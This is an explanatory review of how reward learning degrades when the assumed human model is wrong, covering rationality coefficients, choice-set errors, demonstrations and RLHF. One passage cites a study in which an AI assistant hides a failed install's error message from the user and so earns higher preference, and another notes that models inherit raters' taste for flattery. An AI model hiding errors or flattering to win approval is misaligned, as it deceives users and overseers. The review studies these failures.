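# Which Kinds of Human Feedback Hold Up Best When the Human Model Is Wrong

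## What does it mean for the human model to be wrong?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do and say. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with most of what people want from a household robot or a chatbot. The system tries to learn a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour that represents what the person wants. Each piece of behaviour is called a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions or, for a language model, a whole response.

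People cannot state their reward functions directly, so a system has to learn from feedback that depends on those functions. To do this, it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their feedback. For example, someone who sees a driver brake hard and concludes that the driver wanted to avoid something is using a human model. That conclusion is usually right, but it is wrong if the driver's foot slipped. A human model is misspecified when it differs from the way the person actually produces feedback, which is always true to some degree with real people. The damage from misspecification varies widely and may depend on the kind of feedback the system learns from.

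An engineer can ask for feedback in at least six forms. In a demonstration, the person does the task. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. In a rating, the person scores a single trajectory with a number. In a correction, the person changes part of what the system is doing, as when a cook lowers the angle of a trainee's knife. In a stop, the person only halts the system, as when someone switches off a robot mower that is heading for the flower beds. In a written critique, the person describes what was good or bad.

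### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed how to treat these six seemingly different sorts of evidence as one. It models a person giving feedback as picking one option from a choice set, which is the set of options the learner assumes the person chose from. In a comparison, the choice set is explicit because the person has both trajectories in front of them. In other cases it is implicit, as when someone switches a robot off and the learner has to include the unstated option of letting it run.

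Reward functions score trajectories, though, and pressing an off switch is not a trajectory. Each option therefore needs a mapping to trajectories, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function. Pressing the switch maps to the robot's motion so far, after which the robot stands still. A push on a robot arm maps to the planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. The instruction "avoid the rug" maps to all the paths that stay off the rug, each equally likely. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits ratings into the same scheme by treating a rating as the choice of a number on a scale.

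What remains is a rule for how the person chooses. The framework takes people to be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(c))

Here c is the option, and r(c) is the reward of the trajectory it maps to (or the average reward, if it maps to several). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum of the same expression over the whole choice set gives probabilities. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose three routes home have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A person with β = 1 takes them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With β = 5 they take the best route more than 99 per cent of the time, and with β = 0 they choose at random.

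Jeon and colleagues show why the Boltzmann rule uses an exponential. If all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. They also show that a wider margin means a lower β.

A learner runs the rule backwards. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, observes a choice, and reweights the candidates by how well they predicted it:

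P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The human model is the factor P(c | r). If that factor is wrong, the error carries into every update, even if the engineers built everything else carefully.

For a demonstration, the choice set contains every trajectory the person could have performed, so the probability of the trajectory ξ that they did perform is

P(ξ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)), with the sum over all possible trajectories ξ′.

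When chance affects what happens next, a person can't choose a whole trajectory in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the rule to one action at a time. It scores each action by the reward expected from that action onwards, then multiplies the actions' probabilities together.

For a comparison between trajectories A and B, the choice set has two members:

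P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards.

The two formulas have the same numerator and differ mainly in the denominator. In the comparison, the learner knows both terms of the denominator because it showed the person both options. In the demonstration, the denominator has a term for everything the person could have done but didn't, and nobody observed what those alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner can get an implicit choice set wrong and may then infer a worse reward function.

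### Seven ways to be wrong

A human model is misspecified when it doesn't match the person, which is a different problem from the person being irrational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that a learner with the correct model of a bias could often infer more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one of their driving examples, a far-sighted driver stays in lane whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. The model and the person can fail to match in at least seven ways.

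The learner may assume the wrong β. A person who steers an unfamiliar robot arm with a joystick slips often, and a learner that assumes slips are rare will treat them as evidence of what the person wants. If two options differ by one unit of reward, someone with β = 1 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time, but a learner that assumes β = 5 gives this a probability of only 0.7 per cent. After a single slip, the learner assigns the true reward function a likelihood forty times too low. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

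The human model may also assume the wrong choice set, meaning the options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, bigger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

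People act on wrong beliefs about how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road. The tennis player wanted the ball to go over the net. If the learner assumes that the player knew exactly how the ball would fly, the best explanation is that the player was aiming at the net.

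Short-sightedness is a mistake about the discount factor γ, which is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. Suppose someone can have 1 point now or 10 points ten steps later. If their γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth about 3.5 points to them now, so they wait. If it is 0.5, the later reward is worth about a hundredth of a point, so they take the 1 point. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers from that second choice that the later reward must be less than about 2.9 points, when it is actually 10.

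People may judge by a different standard from the one the model assumes. The usual model for comparisons assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and prefer the larger total. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give the example of a car that loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One clip ends with the higher total, but the other shows better driving decisions. A person who judges the decisions will prefer the second clip, contrary to the model's prediction, even if they see both clips clearly and add up the points correctly.

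The human model can also be wrong about what the person sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant tries to install some software and fails. In one version the error message appears on the screen, and in the other the assistant has sent it where the user will never look. The user prefers the version without the visible error, so a learner that assumes the user saw everything scores hiding errors above showing them.

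The seventh error is misjudging whether the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches someone walk and must work out whether the grass is off limits. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere uses them equally often, while a person who wants to inform the robot deliberately walks on the grass. If the robot starts at even odds, sees someone on the pavement and assumes an ordinary walker, the probability that the grass is off limits rises to two thirds. If it assumes a teacher instead, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, which is unjustified if the person is an ordinary walker.

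A person can depart from the model in several of these ways at once. *MAVRL* (2026) includes tests of single and joint mismatches. In one test, the simulated people answer comparisons almost at random (β = 0.01), while the learner assumes β = 5.

### Noise and bias

Noise is error with no consistent direction. A tired rater may click the wrong button on either side, but these mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, as long as the learner knows roughly how common they are. Systematic bias is error in the same direction each time. If a rater always favours long answers, more data only makes the learner surer of a wrong conclusion. If β is wrong, the learner has misjudged the amount of noise. False beliefs, short-sightedness and the other errors above mostly produce bias.

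The Boltzmann model represents human error only as noise. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one that ignores the feedback and keeps its initial guess. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β from the person's own feedback on practice tasks with a known reward function worked better than using a default β of 1, even for people with systematic biases. These findings are compatible because a lower β, though it does not describe a bias, makes the learner trust biased feedback less, which limits the damage.

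### From a wrong model to a real loss

A small error in the human model does not guarantee a small error in the reward function, nor does a small error in the reward function guarantee a small loss of performance. Milli and Dragan found that a human model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can still lead a robot to worse conclusions about what those people want.

The size of the error in a reward function is an equally poor guide to performance. Adding ten points to every trajectory's score makes the reward function wrong everywhere but doesn't change which trajectory is best. A tiny error can still greatly reduce performance if the system is later used in an environment that magnifies it. For that reason, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the distance between the learned and true reward functions and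 does not prove a bound on performance.

Regret measures the true reward a person loses when a robot acts on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Freedman and colleagues used a similar measure that compares the robot with a learner that knows the correct choice set. They tested five classes of choice-set error in small simulated worlds, and the median regret was zero in every class. The errors changed the robot's beliefs, but usually not enough to change its actions. A few cases went very badly, which raised the average regret.

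A kind of feedback degrades gracefully if small errors in the human model cause only small losses and the losses grow slowly as the errors grow. When loss is plotted against the size of the error, four shapes of curve have appeared in theorems and simulations.

Freedman and colleagues proved that choice-set errors do no harm on average if the person would give the same feedback from either the assumed set or the real one, and if each mismatch is as likely as the same mismatch with the two sets swapped. Each harmful mismatch is then offset by an equally likely helpful one, though a particular person may still encounter the harmful one.

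The curve can slope. For demonstrations, Hong and colleagues proved that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D

where D measures how far the assumed behaviour lies from the real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person actually meets, and c is a positive constant. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The result needs an assumption about people, roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never turns a chocolate lover towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, and also built a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

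Hong and colleagues also showed that without that assumption, a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. When actions vary continuously, one can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a person who differs arbitrarily little from the human model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible value. The construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues doubt that it would arise in practice.

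The worst result is reversal, in which the learner ends up believing the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues observed it when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option, and the person also had options the robot did not know about. In the extreme case, the person's best available feedback looks to the robot like the worst possible feedback for the true reward function, so the robot's beliefs move away from that function.

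Each kind of feedback has one such curve for each way the human model can be wrong. The errors have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to compare the size of a β that is ten times too high with that of one overlooked bag of peanuts. A ranking of the six kinds therefore depends on which mistakes one expects to make.

### Where these assumptions are in use

The Boltzmann formula is still standard in robotics research. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot with a wrong human model could adapt its reward function into a worse one than its designer would have written by hand.

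Training language models applies the same assumption to far more people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The language model is then trained to score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook last updated in late November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that now also includes tasks with checkable answers. AI systems also supply much of the feedback, at less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgement. They have not entirely replaced human data, which companies across the industry still see as a major technical advantage.

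Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI-generated preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Human data is low-bias only by comparison. Lambert's book lists several of its biases that can pass into the finished model, including preferences for long answers, flattery and responses that open well.

Some of the seven errors matter less for chatbots than for robots, at least so far. Most RLHF for language models treats a whole response as a single decision, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that judging by total reward and judging by the quality of decisions are then nearly equivalent. The two differ when training covers long chains of decisions. But unseen facts are already a problem for chatbots. Lang and colleagues observe that people give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the model used.

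## Which errors harm every kind of feedback?

Two of the seven errors, a wrong β and a wrong choice set, can affect all six kinds of feedback, because the Boltzmann formula uses β and a choice set for every kind.

### Trusting the person too much

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

According to the first, if a person always picks the best option, the true reward function is one of the best explanations of their feedback at any assumed β. A learner that expects mistakes and sees none would then only be more hesitant than necessary. However, the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so it holds for some sets of candidate reward functions, such as a function and its mirror image, but not for all. Underestimating β can therefore do harm even when the person always chooses perfectly. Suppose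 someone values apples at 1, pears at 0.9 and plums at 0, and always takes an apple. At β = 1, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 44 per cent, while a rival that values apples at 1 and the other fruits at 0 gives it 58 per cent. After ten apples, the learner favours the rival by about 15 to 1, and the rival gives it no basis for choosing between pears and plums when the apples run out. At β = 100, which suits a person who never makes mistakes, the two candidates explain the choices almost equally well.

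The second proposition is that the learner grows more confident as its assumed β rises. At β = 0 the feedback carries no information, so the learner keeps its initial guess. As β approaches infinity, a single choice rules out every reward function under which a better option was available. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence need not rise steadily between them. In the fruit example, the learner is undecided at β = 0, leans towards the rival at β = 1 and is undecided again at β = 100.

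The third proposition concerns mistakes. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by some gap in reward, then

P(choice | true reward function) ≤ exp(−assumed β · gap)

For a gap of one point, the limit is 37 per cent at an assumed β of 1 and less than 0.005 per cent at 10.

An example with five comparisons shows the damage. Suppose the learner is choosing between two reward functions that are exact opposites, and considers them equally likely at first. The options in each comparison differ by one point, and the person answers 70 per cent of comparisons correctly, which corresponds to a β of 0.85. There is a 16 per cent chance that at least three of the five answers will be wrong.

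Each answer multiplies the odds by exp(assumed β) in favour of the reward function it agrees with. After three wrong answers and two right ones, the odds are exp(assumed β) to 1 in favour of the wrong function. If the learner assumes the correct β of 0.85, the odds are 2.3 to 1 and it is 70 per cent sure of the wrong function. If it assumes β = 10, the odds are 22,000 to 1 and it is more than 99.99 per cent sure.

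Both learners have the same best guess, so the difference matters only if they have an option other than acting on it. Suppose acting on the right reward function gains one point, acting on the wrong one loses three, and waiting leaves the score unchanged. The learner with the correct β would wait or ask a sixth question, while the one that assumes β = 10 would act. Overconfidence can also override what a learner already knew. If both had started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the truth, the same five answers would leave the learner with the correct β 79 per cent sure of the truth, and the one with β = 10 less than 0.05 per cent sure.

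In this example, underestimating β slows learning. After 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, a learner that assumes β = 0.1 assigns a probability of 69 per cent to the true reward function, compared with 99.9 per cent for one that assumes β = 0.85.

A newer experiment supports erring on the low side when estimating β. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained a learner in small grid worlds on 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, pairing each of four true values of β with each of four assumed ones. When demonstrations were scarce, the learner did best with an assumed β below the true value. Overall, a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate. The test measured the probability the learner gave to the best action, not regret.

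### Why a wrong β can also be harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seem to contradict all this. They prove that a learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies (rules that give the probability of each action in each state) in the right order if it learns from the demonstrations of a Boltzmann-rational person.

The Boltzmann formula contains β and the reward function only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of someone who labels a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time. Halving either β or the difference in reward lowers their accuracy to 75 per cent.

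A learner can therefore make up for a wrong β by changing the size of the rewards. Suppose it assumes β = 10 and sees thousands of answers from the person who is right 70 per cent of the time. If it can choose any reward function, it will conclude that the options differ by 0.085 points instead of 1, but it will still rank the better option higher.

The learner in the five-comparison example couldn't do this, partly because it had so little data. Skalse and Abate's result applies to a learner that has in effect seen unlimited demonstrations and knows the person's whole policy. Most of five answers can easily be wrong by chance, and a high β then makes the learner certain of the wrong conclusion.

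The learner also had only two candidates, both of a fixed size, so it could not shrink the difference to 0.085. Ghosal and colleagues' experiments had both limitations, because they gave the learner five pieces of feedback at a time and considered only reward functions of one fixed size.

Fixing the overall size of the weights can do harm even with unlimited data. Suppose someone gives speed a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.8, and answers with β = 0.85. Half the comparisons differ by one unit of speed and half by one unit of safety. The learner assumes β = 10 and allows only weights whose squares add up to 1, as these do. With enough answers, its estimates settle at about 0.06 for speed and 1.00 for safety. If both weights were large, β = 10 would predict far fewer mistakes than the person makes. A tiny weight on speed fits the answers better because it predicts nearly random choices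 in the speed comparisons, but it wrongly implies that the person hardly cares about speed.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) caps the size of the reward function instead of fixing it. A wrong β then only rescales the reward function, as long as the result stays within the cap. Only an underestimated β can push it past the cap, because the learner then needs larger rewards to explain why the person is so reliable. This reverses the usual advice to err low on β. That advice is therefore good when feedback is scarce, but it is not a general rule.

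### When more feedback makes things worse

More data can correct for a wrong β because the person is still right more often than not. But suppose they are right only 40 per cent of the time on one type of pair, such as a long answer and a short one. The table shows how often most of their answers will be wrong.

| Number of comparisons | Person is right 70% of the time | Person is right 40% of the time |
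|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |
| 101 | Less than 0.01% | 98% |

Lowering β only delays the wrong conclusion. After 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, a learner that assumes β = 0.1 assigns a probability of 88 per cent to the wrong reward function. After 200 right and 300 wrong, that probability is more than 99.99 per cent.

The learner may also fail to detect the problem. If a quarter of all pairs are of this type and the person is right 70 per cent of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 62.5 per cent, about the same as that of an ordinary, slightly careless person with a β of about 0.5.

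In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in a language model. Each training pair contained a sound answer and one that reflected a known error of judgement, such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated biased people by marking the unsound answer as preferred three times out of four. Training on these preferences reduced the model's rate of sound answers from 42.4 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, whether the assumed β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Changing β for every comparison at once mainly changes the size of the learned rewards, so it can't turn a wrong ranking into a right one.

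Using a separate β for each comparison worked. A second language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and the learner gave a lower β to preferences that seemed biased. The trained model then chose the sound answer 67.6 per cent of the time. The gain over a fixed β depended on how accurately the second model recognised the bias. Where it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, the score rose by over 80 percentage points, but where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the score rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model's judgements.

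### The wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues sort choice-set errors by two features. The letter in each class name shows whether the person was able to choose the best option across both sets (A) or not (B). The number shows whether the robot's assumed set is smaller than the real one (1), larger (2) or partly overlapping (3). There is no class B1, because if the assumed set lies inside the real one, the person can choose every option in both. The scheme also leaves out cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, since the robot can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

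To compare the classes, Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each grid had patches of lava and a goal in one corner, and every step carried a small penalty. The robot was given the value the person placed on the goal, but had to infer how the person felt about lava and time. They tested six random pairs of real and assumed choice sets per class in each grid, or 24 cases per class. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to them.

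The median regret was zero throughout, but the averages differed. Negative regret means the robot did better than it would have with the correct choice set.

| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Assumed set compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Larger | 0.228 |
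| B3 | No | Overlapping | 2.059 |

The worst case in B3 had a regret of 24.7, while the worst in B2 had a regret of 1.6. The B3 case alone accounts for about half of B3's average, so the experiment is better evidence that disasters can happen than of how often they happen.

The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one class into the other, as in Freedman and colleagues' theorem about errors that cancel out. The theorem is of little help when an engineer's errors all go the same way, though. Errors in robots that learn from demonstrations tend to do so, because these robots usually assume that the person could have done anything physically possible.

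Random choice sets are also unlike real human limitations, so Freedman and colleagues added a more realistic case in which the person hears the word "goal" and considers only routes that end there. The best route avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so the person doesn't think of it and demonstrates a long route through lava instead. The robot assumes that the person considered the lava-free route and rejected it, and the resulting regret is 0.666.

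### How the learner can conclude the opposite

Suppose a person loses one point for every square of lava they cross. They can choose only between a route with six squares of lava and one with seven, so they take the one with six. The robot wrongly believes that they chose from routes with zero, three and six squares. It considers two explanations, that the person loses one point per square or gains one, and assumes β = 1.

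The robot would expect a person who dislikes lava to take the six-square route 0.2 per cent of the time, and one who likes lava to take it 95 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, it becomes 99.8 per cent sure that the person likes lava after seeing them take that route. With the correct choice set, it would have been 73 per cent sure that they dislike lava.

This reversal is a B3 error, and it depends on the person's route having the most lava of any route in the assumed set. If the robot also believed that the person could have taken a route with 12 squares of lava, the six-square route would no longer look like an attempt to touch as much lava as possible, and the odds would return to about even.

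### Which kinds of feedback have a known choice set?

The risk of this error varies with the kind of feedback. The table gives the usual choice set for each kind, mostly following Jeon and colleagues.

| Kind of feedback | Assumed choice set | Does the learner know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Yes |
| Rating | The numbers on the scale | Yes, but not what each number means to the person |
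| Stop | Stopping or letting the system run | Partly |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | No |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | No |
| Written critique | Everything the person could have written | No |

Comparisons are safest here, but the person may still not look properly at both options. For stops, even researchers disagree about which options the person considered. Jeon and colleagues assume two, pressing the button or doing nothing, while Ghosal and colleagues assume the person considered every moment at which they could have pressed it.

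A demonstration can rule out more reward functions than a comparison can, because the person chose it from a much larger set of alternatives. The learner gets that extra information only if those alternatives were really available.

An engineer can sometimes get a safer choice set by giving up some of the information in the feedback. For example, Jeon and colleagues describe treating a correction as a comparison between the robot's original trajectory and the improved one. The learner then assumes only that the person preferred the new trajectory to the old one, not that they picked the best of all possible pushes.

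### Assuming that the person could do less

When the learner has to guess which options a person had, it can choose whether to err toward too many or too few. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for assuming too few. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so awkward that even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes they could have spilled any amount, including none, it concludes that they wanted to spill it.

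Jonnavittula and Losey prove that in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the set of options a person could choose from becomes certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates it learns nothing. The robot learns nothing when the assumed set contains only what the person did, because every reward function then explains the demonstration equally well. The proofs assume that the person always picks their best available option.

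The robot can't rely on the person to reveal what they are able to do, because people who are trying to teach avoid bad demonstrations. If someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates alternative versions of each demonstration, with small random errors, fewer joystick movements or steadier inputs. Most of these spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

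Freedman and colleagues recommend the opposite, a large assumed set, because it makes the helpful class A2 more likely and the dangerous class B3 less likely. But A2 requires that the person could choose the best option, and the coffee carrier couldn't. For someone like that, a larger set leads to B2, where average regret was positive.

Both remedies add options worse than what the person did. The added options were the 12-square route in the lava example and the clumsier trajectories in the coffee example. Whether to add better options as well depends on whether the person could have managed them.

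The two papers' findings about confidence also conflict. Freedman and colleagues found that too small a set tended to make the robot overconfident and too large a set underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey proved the reverse for perfect choosers. Their simulations with less reliable people gave the same result as their proof, so assuming a perfect chooser does not by itself explain the conflict.

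Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their method on ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. It produced more accurate reward functions and lower regret than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything. It also beat a robot that compared each demonstration only with randomly disturbed copies, which suggests that a small choice set is not enough and its alternatives matter too. However, the researchers designed the tasks so that nobody could demonstrate them properly, which favours a method built for people with limited control. If someone tilted a cup on purpose, a robot using this method could treat the tilt as a mistake and correct it.

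## How far astray can demonstrations lead?

A learner can misinterpret a demonstration even with exact information about which options the person had. Someone comparing two clips can judge what is in front of them, but someone demonstrating a task chooses each action based on what they expect to happen next, so the learner needs information about those expectations to interpret the action. Researchers use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

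The usual human model gives an action a in a situation s the score

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the total reward the person expects from there on, and E is the average over the situations that might come next. The person then follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q in place of the reward. The goal is to learn only r, but the rest of the formula consists of guesses about the person's mind. E depends on how they believe the world works, γ on how far ahead they look, and V on how well they plan their later actions. If one of these guesses is wrong, the learner often has to distort r to make the formula fit what the person did.

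*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner with the wrong human model still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. The error may therefore not be obvious from the result. Even the right model can leave several candidates, because different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out.

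Records of demonstrations can also leave out information the expert used. A doctor may withhold a drug because of something the patient mentioned that nobody wrote down. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such gaps can make good decisions look poor and so mislead the learner. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

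### Small errors with small consequences

Hong and colleagues are mostly hopeful about demonstrations, even though they proved that a person arbitrarily close to the human model can mislead the learner badly. In a simplified version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but vastly overrates a narrow range around 0.99. The range can be so narrow that they pick from it less than once in a thousand choices, so their behaviour almost matches the model. If the learner observes only one choice and it falls in that range, the learner will infer that the person prefers high numbers.

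The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one, but when actions vary continuously, this requirement is too weak to exclude flukes. A number in the sliver is more likely than any single number outside it, yet the person's action rarely falls in the sliver.

Their positive theorem avoids this problem by averaging over the demonstrations that the person would really give. Its bound is (2/c) · D, where D is the gap between assumed and real behaviour. The theorem requires people to satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. For any one action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must form a single hill with no level stretch. The constant c is the hill's smallest curvature. If c is close to zero, quite different reward functions predict nearly the same behaviour, and the bound becomes very loose.

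For example, suppose one option is better than another by 2.75 points. The learner assumes β = 1, which predicts that the person will choose correctly 94 per cent of the time, but the person's β is 0.8 and they choose correctly only 90 per cent of the time. D is then 0.012. With plenty of data, the learner's estimate of the difference approaches 2.2 points, a squared error of 0.3. If the difference could have been anything from −5 to 5, c is 0.0066 and the bound allows a squared error of 3.5, about twelve times the actual error.

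Hong and colleagues' counterexample to the condition is a three-by-three grid. From the centre, going up is the best move if the unknown reward lies between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it lies between 4 and 6. A person who goes up could therefore have either a low or a high reward, and the curve has two peaks.

They also worked out what the theorem implies for particular biases. If the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor, then

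D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |assumed γ − real γ| / [(1 − assumed γ)(1 − real γ)]

The bound grows linearly with the error, but the slope can be very steep. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, an assumed γ of 0.98 and a real one of 0.97, the bound is 500, whereas D was 0.012 in the last example. The bound is this large because of its denominator. One point at every step forever is worth 50 points now if γ is 0.98, but only 33 if γ is 0.97. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing for people who look far ahead. The paper's formula for false beliefs about how the world works has a similar denominator and the same weakness.

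The experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. Hong and colleagues built three eight-by-four grids, each with lava, a goal worth 3 points and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Every move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner inferred the value of the goal from the behaviour of a simulated person with one of two biases. People who underestimated the risk of slipping headed for the distant goal when the stopping place was safer, while short-sighted people settled for the stopping place. With both biases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with D. In one grid, a given mistake about slipping caused a much larger error than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more, so the change in behaviour predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did.

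They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed, and others were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single artificial pilot to imitate them all. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's human model started as a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation pilot. The more they mixed in, the more accurately the learner located the pad, and no small error in the model produced a terrible result. This is the best evidence in the paper that the theorem's optimistic conclusion applies to real people, but the test was easy because the researchers improved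 the model by adding the right answer to it. An engineer who tries to correct a human model may introduce new errors.

### When no error is small enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They call a human model robust to a given mistake, within some margin, if every reward function that fits the person's behaviour under that model lies within the margin of the true one. This must hold for every possible true reward function, so a single counterexample shows that the model is not robust. They also require that the learner would stay within the margin if its model were right, and that the person never does anything the model rules out. They assume the learner has unlimited data.

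Reward functions are compared here using a distance called STARC. It first removes differences that don't affect how the two functions rank policies, then scales both functions to the same size and halves the remaining distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. The distance also sets an upper limit on the share of the available reward that someone can lose by following the wrong function.

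Some mistakes in the human model, such as a wrong β, do no harm given unlimited data. Skalse and Abate also proved in their earlier paper that a learner using the Boltzmann model finds the best policy from anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. This guarantee does not hold for a learner that assumes perfect choices.

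More generally, the Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those people who act as it would predict for someone with a slightly different reward function. Villin and colleagues derive a guarantee for such people by assuming that one nearby reward function explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. A wrong β is a special case. Under this assumption, the reward the person loses grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so doubling the error in β from 10 to 20 per cent at most quadruples the loss.

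Real biases may not fit this description. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers generated 100 trajectories and fitted rewards, a discount factor and amounts of randomness to them, but even the best fit did not capture how the driver behaved.

Skalse and Abate call a model continuous if a slight change in the reward function causes only a slight change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. Their most general negative result is that no continuous model is robust to even arbitrarily small changes in behaviour, whatever margin of error is allowed in the inferred reward, short of a complete reversal. Suppose one person values tea at 0.01 points more than coffee, and another values it at 0.01 points less. With β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per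 cent. Their preferences are opposite, but a shift of half a percentage point would make one look like the other.

Excluding people who hardly care doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a gain of 90 points now and a loss of 100 at the next step add up to zero.

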